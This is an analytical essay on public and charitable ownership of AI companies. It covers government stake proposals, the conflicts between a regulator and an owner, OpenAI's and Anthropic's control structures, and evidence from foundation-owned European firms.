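A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion, and the United States has about 342 million residents.

- If the government sold the stake and shared out the proceeds, each resident would get about $146, once.
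- If it kept the stake and paid out 4% of its value each year, each resident would get about $5.85 a year.

The yearly payments would take 25 years to add up to the $146, but the public would still own shares at the end. The reason to keep the shares is the chance of an extreme rise in their value. If the company's value rose tenfold in a decade, the yearly payment would rise to about $58, while a public that had sold its shares would get nothing more. This assumes that dividends cover the payments. If the fund instead had to sell 4% of its shares every year, it would own only 3.3% of the company after ten years, and the payment would be about $39.

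Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 per resident. To pay every American $1,000 a year at a 4% rate, a fund would need $8.6 trillion. A 5% stake in AI companies would be worth that much only if the companies were worth $171 trillion, well above the world's yearly output. A single 5% gift of shares would therefore be small at today's values, and would become important only if AI companies grew larger than any business in history.

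The Fulcrum also calls 5% too little. It proposes that the government sell ten-year bonds every month and invest the money for a decade, so that the fund renews itself. The public would keep only the difference between the return and the interest. If $1 trillion of borrowed money earned 7% and cost 4.5%, each resident would get about $73 a year. In a bad decade, taxpayers would owe more than the fund held, a risk they would not face with a gift of shares.

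### The state as regulator and owner

While the administration discussed owning part of OpenAI, it was already deciding when the company could release its models. OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had warned Altman not to release it without approval. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a vested interest in those decisions.

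That interest is easy to exaggerate. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of yearly federal spending. The government already has a larger interest in every profitable company through its 21% tax, and few people think this disqualifies it from regulating those companies. But the tax applies to all companies alike. If OpenAI gives the government shares and Anthropic does not, the government will have a financial reason to favor OpenAI when it regulates them both. Equal stakes in all the AI laboratories would remove that bias, though not a bias toward the industry as a whole.

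Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Giving away 5% of the company would be a reasonable price for that protection. If OpenAI's owners saw a one in five chance that strict rules would cost them a quarter of the company's value, their expected loss would also be 5%.

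The Decoder also worries that a government with shares would have a reason to rescue the company with taxpayers' money. This seems to me the weaker objection, since Washington rescued the insurer AIG and General Motors in the 2008 crisis without owning shares in either beforehand. It took shares as part of the rescues, making about $23 billion on AIG and losing about $11 billion on General Motors. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, but no law can stop a later Congress from using other money.

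Norway separates the roles of shareholder and regulator better than the American plans do. Its finance ministry sets the rules for its oil fund, and a unit of the central bank does the investing. The fund buys shares only in foreign companies and may hold at most 10% of the votes in any of them. An American AI fund could not avoid American companies, but Congress could give the shares to a body that has no part in approving AI models.

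### Political direction of companies

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned in response to Sanders that nationalizing AI would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". Two recent cases lend his warning some support. US Steel gave the White House a golden share, which carries veto rights, to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. SiliconANGLE reports that the government can use the share to block plant closures. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

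Sanders wants political direction of the companies, and his team told Cappelletti and Kim that the 50% figure was meant to give the public decision-making power. His bill tells commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as the fund's finances, a list long enough that a commissioner could defend almost any vote. Non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, would let the fund collect returns without voting on company decisions. The government would still have many other ways to influence the companies, because it licenses chips, buys software and reviews models.

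### Stakes without legal authority

The Intel deal at least had a law behind it, since Congress had approved the grants, though critics doubted that the CHIPS Act allowed the government to take shares instead. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for the government to take shares in the AI companies.

A company may give away shares if its directors judge that the gift serves the company. Supporters can say that OpenAI volunteered, but it is hard to call a gift voluntary when the government receiving it can delay the giver's next product. The chip-sales deal had the same problem. Even if both sides are content, other companies learn that they may have to pay for a permit, and nobody has voted on the price.

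The remedy is a statute with a published formula that applies to every company above a certain size. Congress would still have to draft it carefully, because the Constitution requires direct taxes to be divided among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on shares, so Sanders's bill calls its levy an excise. Shareholders would surely challenge that label in court, and would probably also argue that taking half a company seizes property without fair payment.

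### Gains that stop at the border

An American public wealth fund would pay Americans, although Canada helped fund the early research on neural networks, people all over the world wrote the text that the models learned from, and workers everywhere may lose their jobs to AI. OpenAI's policy paper focuses on the United States but also says that "the solutions" must "ultimately be global", as quoted by The Decoder.

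Governments answer to their own citizens, and Alaska pays its oil dividend only to Alaska residents. Other countries can also buy AI shares. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including large holdings in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. But Norway bought its shares at market price with oil money, and a poor country has no such savings to invest. People there would receive a share only through a promise that crosses borders, such as a windfall clause, and the payments would be small at first. Divided among everyone alive, the $50 billion stake would come to about $6 each if the owner sold it, or 24 cents a year if the owner kept it and paid an annual dividend.

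## Who holds control

Receiving a dividend or royalty from an AI company does not give a citizen or charity the power to delay the release of a dangerous model. Only people with control rights have that power, and a company can give those rights to someone who has no claim on its profits. A funder who cares about safety or broad benefit, and who cannot get both money and control rights, has to decide which to ask for.

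### Half the profits or every board seat

Imagine an AI company that earns $100 billion a year and two foundations that made different deals with it. The income foundation receives half the profits but has no votes, while the board foundation appoints and can dismiss every director but receives no money.

Suppose the company finishes a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The board foundation can replace any directors who want to release it, but the income foundation can only object. The income foundation also has a financial reason not to object, because it would lose $10 billion if a delay cost the company $20 billion in profit.

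Suppose the model is safe but hundreds of millions of people cannot afford it. The income foundation could buy a $20-a-month subscription for about 208 million of them every year. The board foundation's directors could cut prices, but the other shareholders would lose money and might sue.

The income foundation could try to buy control of the company. If the company's shares are worth 25 times its yearly profit, or $2.5 trillion, the foundation could buy 2% of them a year and would need about 25 years to own half, assuming that the shares on sale carry votes. The board foundation could try to get income by having the directors it appoints make charitable gifts to it from the company. Delaware courts use 10% of taxable income as a guide for such gifts, which might come to $10 billion a year, though a court would examine them closely because the foundation appointed the directors.

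The income foundation's half is also less secure than it sounds, because directors decide how much profit to pay out. The German engineering company Bosch has a similar arrangement. A charity, the Robert Bosch Foundation, owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. A separate trust company, whose members include former Bosch executives, holds about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. Bosch pays the charity enough to run a large grant programme but keeps most of its profit in the business.

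Votes look clearly better for a funder who wants safety, but how much better depends on three probabilities:

- *p*, the chance that the company would otherwise release something catastrophic
- *q*, the chance that the controllers notice in time and manage to stop it
- *r*, the chance that no rival soon releases something just as dangerous

Control lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *p* × *q* × *r*, which is 0.75 percentage points if *p* is 5%, *q* is 30% and *r* is 50%. That is a large reduction if billions of people could die. But if the controllers cannot enforce their decisions, *q* is close to zero and the $50 billion a year would probably do more good than control. Events at the AI companies so far are mostly evidence about *q*.

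### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sold all of the company to Google in 2014 and tried to keep some control by agreement. They said the terms of the sale included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. Google never named the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure. They considered a form that nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, told DeepMind staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

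DeepMind had very little to bargain with by then. Google owned every share and paid the bills, and DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research team. In 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The founders might have won a binding structure in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell.

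### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders lacked. In November 2023 it had six members, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat. On November 17, four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

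Nobody disputed that the four had the votes to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the staff. The dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

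Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because the company already had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology and could have continued the work with the same people. If the directors had held out, they would have kept legal control of an organization with hardly any staff, and the research would have moved to a company with no charitable mission. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

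The dismissal is not enough to show that a nonprofit's control is worthless when staff and investors can leave, because the directors handled it badly. They gave no detailed reason and had no successor whom the staff would accept. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the decision. Employees might have reacted differently to published evidence that a model was dangerous, or they might have left anyway, since they had a great deal of money at stake.

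Either way, *q* was much lower in 2023 than OpenAI's legal documents implied. The power to dismiss a chief executive depends on who else has the right to use the technology and on what employees lose by leaving. A funder who wants real control should therefore read the licences and staff share agreements as carefully as the rules for electing directors.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

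OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general left the Foundation in charge of choosing the company's directors and gave its Safety and Security Committee a direct power over releases. According to Stokel-Walker, a decision on a risky model now runs as follows:

1. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
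3. The Foundation's committee can require changes or halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

If the company resisted, the Foundation could replace its directors, and the new directors could replace Altman. The committee's power over a single release is valuable because it lets the Foundation act without dismissing anyone. The directors of 2023 had no written intermediate step like this, and removing Altman started the revolt.

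The two boards overlap heavily, which weakens the Foundation's power over the company's directors. Someone who sits on both might approve a release as a company director and then, as a Foundation director, have to judge whether the company's directors should keep their seats. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but adds that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

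OpenAI has partly separated the boards of its Foundation and its company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Two independent directors can warn of problems, but they cannot outvote colleagues who serve on both boards.

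The Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $190 billion, creates another conflict of interest. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the stake would lose about $19 billion, more than 400 times what the Foundation gave in grants in 2025. A charity that took its mission seriously would accept that loss to prevent a catastrophe, but that would be harder if the model were only probably dangerous.

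The Foundation would keep control after a public share offering. Even if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, its special Class N stock would still let it choose the directors, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Selling the shares would remove most of the financial conflict and make the Foundation close to the imagined board foundation, but with a large endowment. It would also mean giving up the gains from an extreme outcome.

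Public shareholders in OpenAI would own part of a company whose controller must put a charitable mission ahead of the share price. *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI disclose all the risks of this arrangement.

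The public offering could help the Foundation by forcing OpenAI to publish much more about its business. Aprill complains that outsiders can hardly judge the company's governance because it has to disclose so little. But a daily share price would also show everyone how much a halted release had cost, and shareholders who lost money could sue. Employees could sell their shares whenever they liked, which would make it easier either to leave in protest against the board or to stay and support it.

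### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave control of its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees who own no Anthropic stock and elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has to use this power to make Anthropic balance its shareholders' interests with those of the public. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, being a public benefit corporation was not enough because the law permits directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect them, remove them or sue them. Anthropic therefore created the trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder".

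Anthropic has five classes of stock, which almost completely separate financial rights from voting rights. Its investor prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describe the structure.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
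| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The Public Benefit Fund holds about 847 million Class N shares, or about 5% of Anthropic. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. The fund resembles the imagined income foundation, but its share is much smaller. The trust resembles the board foundation.

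The founders' special share elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. If they all gave away 80% of those ordinary shares, in line with their pledge, they would together keep about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share follows the public's votes. The special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

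Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The Swiss business magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it would have to do so through the directors it elects. The company must tell the trust in advance about some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so that those directors have time to object. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to release a dangerous model to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power over such releases.

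The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty in October, which left three directors from the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, usually has the deciding vote when the board ties, so the trustees gave that vote back to him by leaving the seat empty.

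Shareholders can also change the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the lawyers who helped to design it, set out three ways to amend its rules:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors agree on a change, but only until the trust gains the right to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of the shareholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

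The last method was meant to protect investors if the trustees behaved badly, and the majority it requires rises over time. For three years Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that the agreement would make it obvious that the trust had no real power. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, as Rijo reported.

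Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust therefore has power, but the people it supervises can remove that power if they agree. If the trustees' directors blocked a release that management wanted, the outcome would depend on whether the employees sided with the trustees or the founders. Employees also decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, but Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote. Those who join a competitor lose their voting stock.

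The trustees may not be the people most likely to notice a technical danger. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the first five, who included Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. By then, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a sudden takeover of the board harder.

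### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for generations, and their record is longer than that of any AI company. Carlsberg's founder created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still has about three-quarters of the brewer's votes with roughly 30% of the capital. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drugmaker that sells Ozempic. It owns all the company's A shares, which make up about 24% of the capital and carry ten times as many votes as B shares, and another 4% of the capital in B shares. Its part of the votes is

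(24 × 10 + 4) / (24 × 10 + 76) = 244 / 316, or about 77%.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that have other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, kept the same owners for longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

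The evidence on profits is reassuring too. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies under foundation control did at least as well as other listed companies. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a later review, calls the model financially sustainable and says these companies tend to pay employees well and dismiss them less often. It also warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

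The choice of companies and the funding of the research both limit how much a funder should infer from this. Founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, so it would probably have outlived the average company under any owner. The researchers have also taken money from the institutions they study. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the 2018 study. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of 1.05 million kroner, about $160,000. This funding does not make the findings wrong, but independent replication would be useful.

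The difference in purpose matters most for AI. An industrial foundation's main goal is to preserve its company, and its charter usually requires this. A foundation that wants AI to be safe must be willing to let its company lose customers, or even fail. Long survival and steady profits show that charities can be competent owners, but give little evidence of whether a charity would stop its company from selling its best product. Danish foundations also keep control partly by borrowing little and growing patiently, while AI companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time.

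Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, measured the "managerial distance" between Danish foundations and their companies, which is greater when different people run the two. They found that companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better financially, and thought this was because separate managers judge a company more objectively. The same reasoning counts against the overlap between OpenAI's boards, though their study measured profits, not safety.

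Novo Nordisk's foundation used its control in 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. It demanded sweeping changes to the board, and in October the chair and six other directors said they would leave. In November, shareholders elected the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board. Novo Nordisk's employees did not threaten to leave together. No competitor had offered to hire them all, and they could not have taken the company's patents and factories with them. A foundation can therefore enforce its decisions when a company's value lies mainly in assets its staff cannot take with them, which was much less true of OpenAI in 2023.

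### To whom the controllers answer

Many critics object that people who control a company to serve a mission answer to nobody. A shareholder who makes a bad decision loses money, and voters can remove a politician. Anthropic's founders helped pick its first trustees. The trustees choose their own successors and own no shares, so one who makes a terrible mistake loses only reputation. Frazier described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

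Anthropic responds that ordinary directors are not accountable to the public either. They answer to shareholders, who bear only a small part of the harm if an AI system causes a disaster. That is a good reason not to leave safety to shareholders, but it doesn't show that five self-selecting trustees will judge better.

Defenders of unusual control can also point out that investors accept it. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the best prospects can probably insist on special shares more easily, so the shares may not have caused the gains. The figures suggest that investors can do well without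 much say, but they don't measure whether the public does well too.

The power to override a trust makes trustees answerable, but to the wrong people if the aim is safety. Anthropic's founders and employees could take away the trustees' powers, and the trustees know it. They would have most reason to fear this in the kind of dispute for which Anthropic created the trust. Without any override, though, a handful of trustees could damage a $1.5 trillion company, and no one would have a remedy. Anthropic raises the majority required for an override as the technology grows more powerful, which is a sensible compromise only if insiders cannot reach the final majority by themselves.

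A public official could supervise the controllers instead. OpenAI's Foundation already answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whereas Anthropic was never a charity and has no similar agreement. But officials have interests of their own. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company to diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trust gave up a $12.5 billion offer. He protected jobs in the town of Hershey, but the trust's beneficiaries, needy children at a boarding school, might have chosen differently.

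Disclosure is easier to get but is a weaker check, since readers who disagree with the trustees cannot vote them out. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a promised yearly series, ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could go further and publish their reasons whenever they appoint or remove a director, or decline to use a power.
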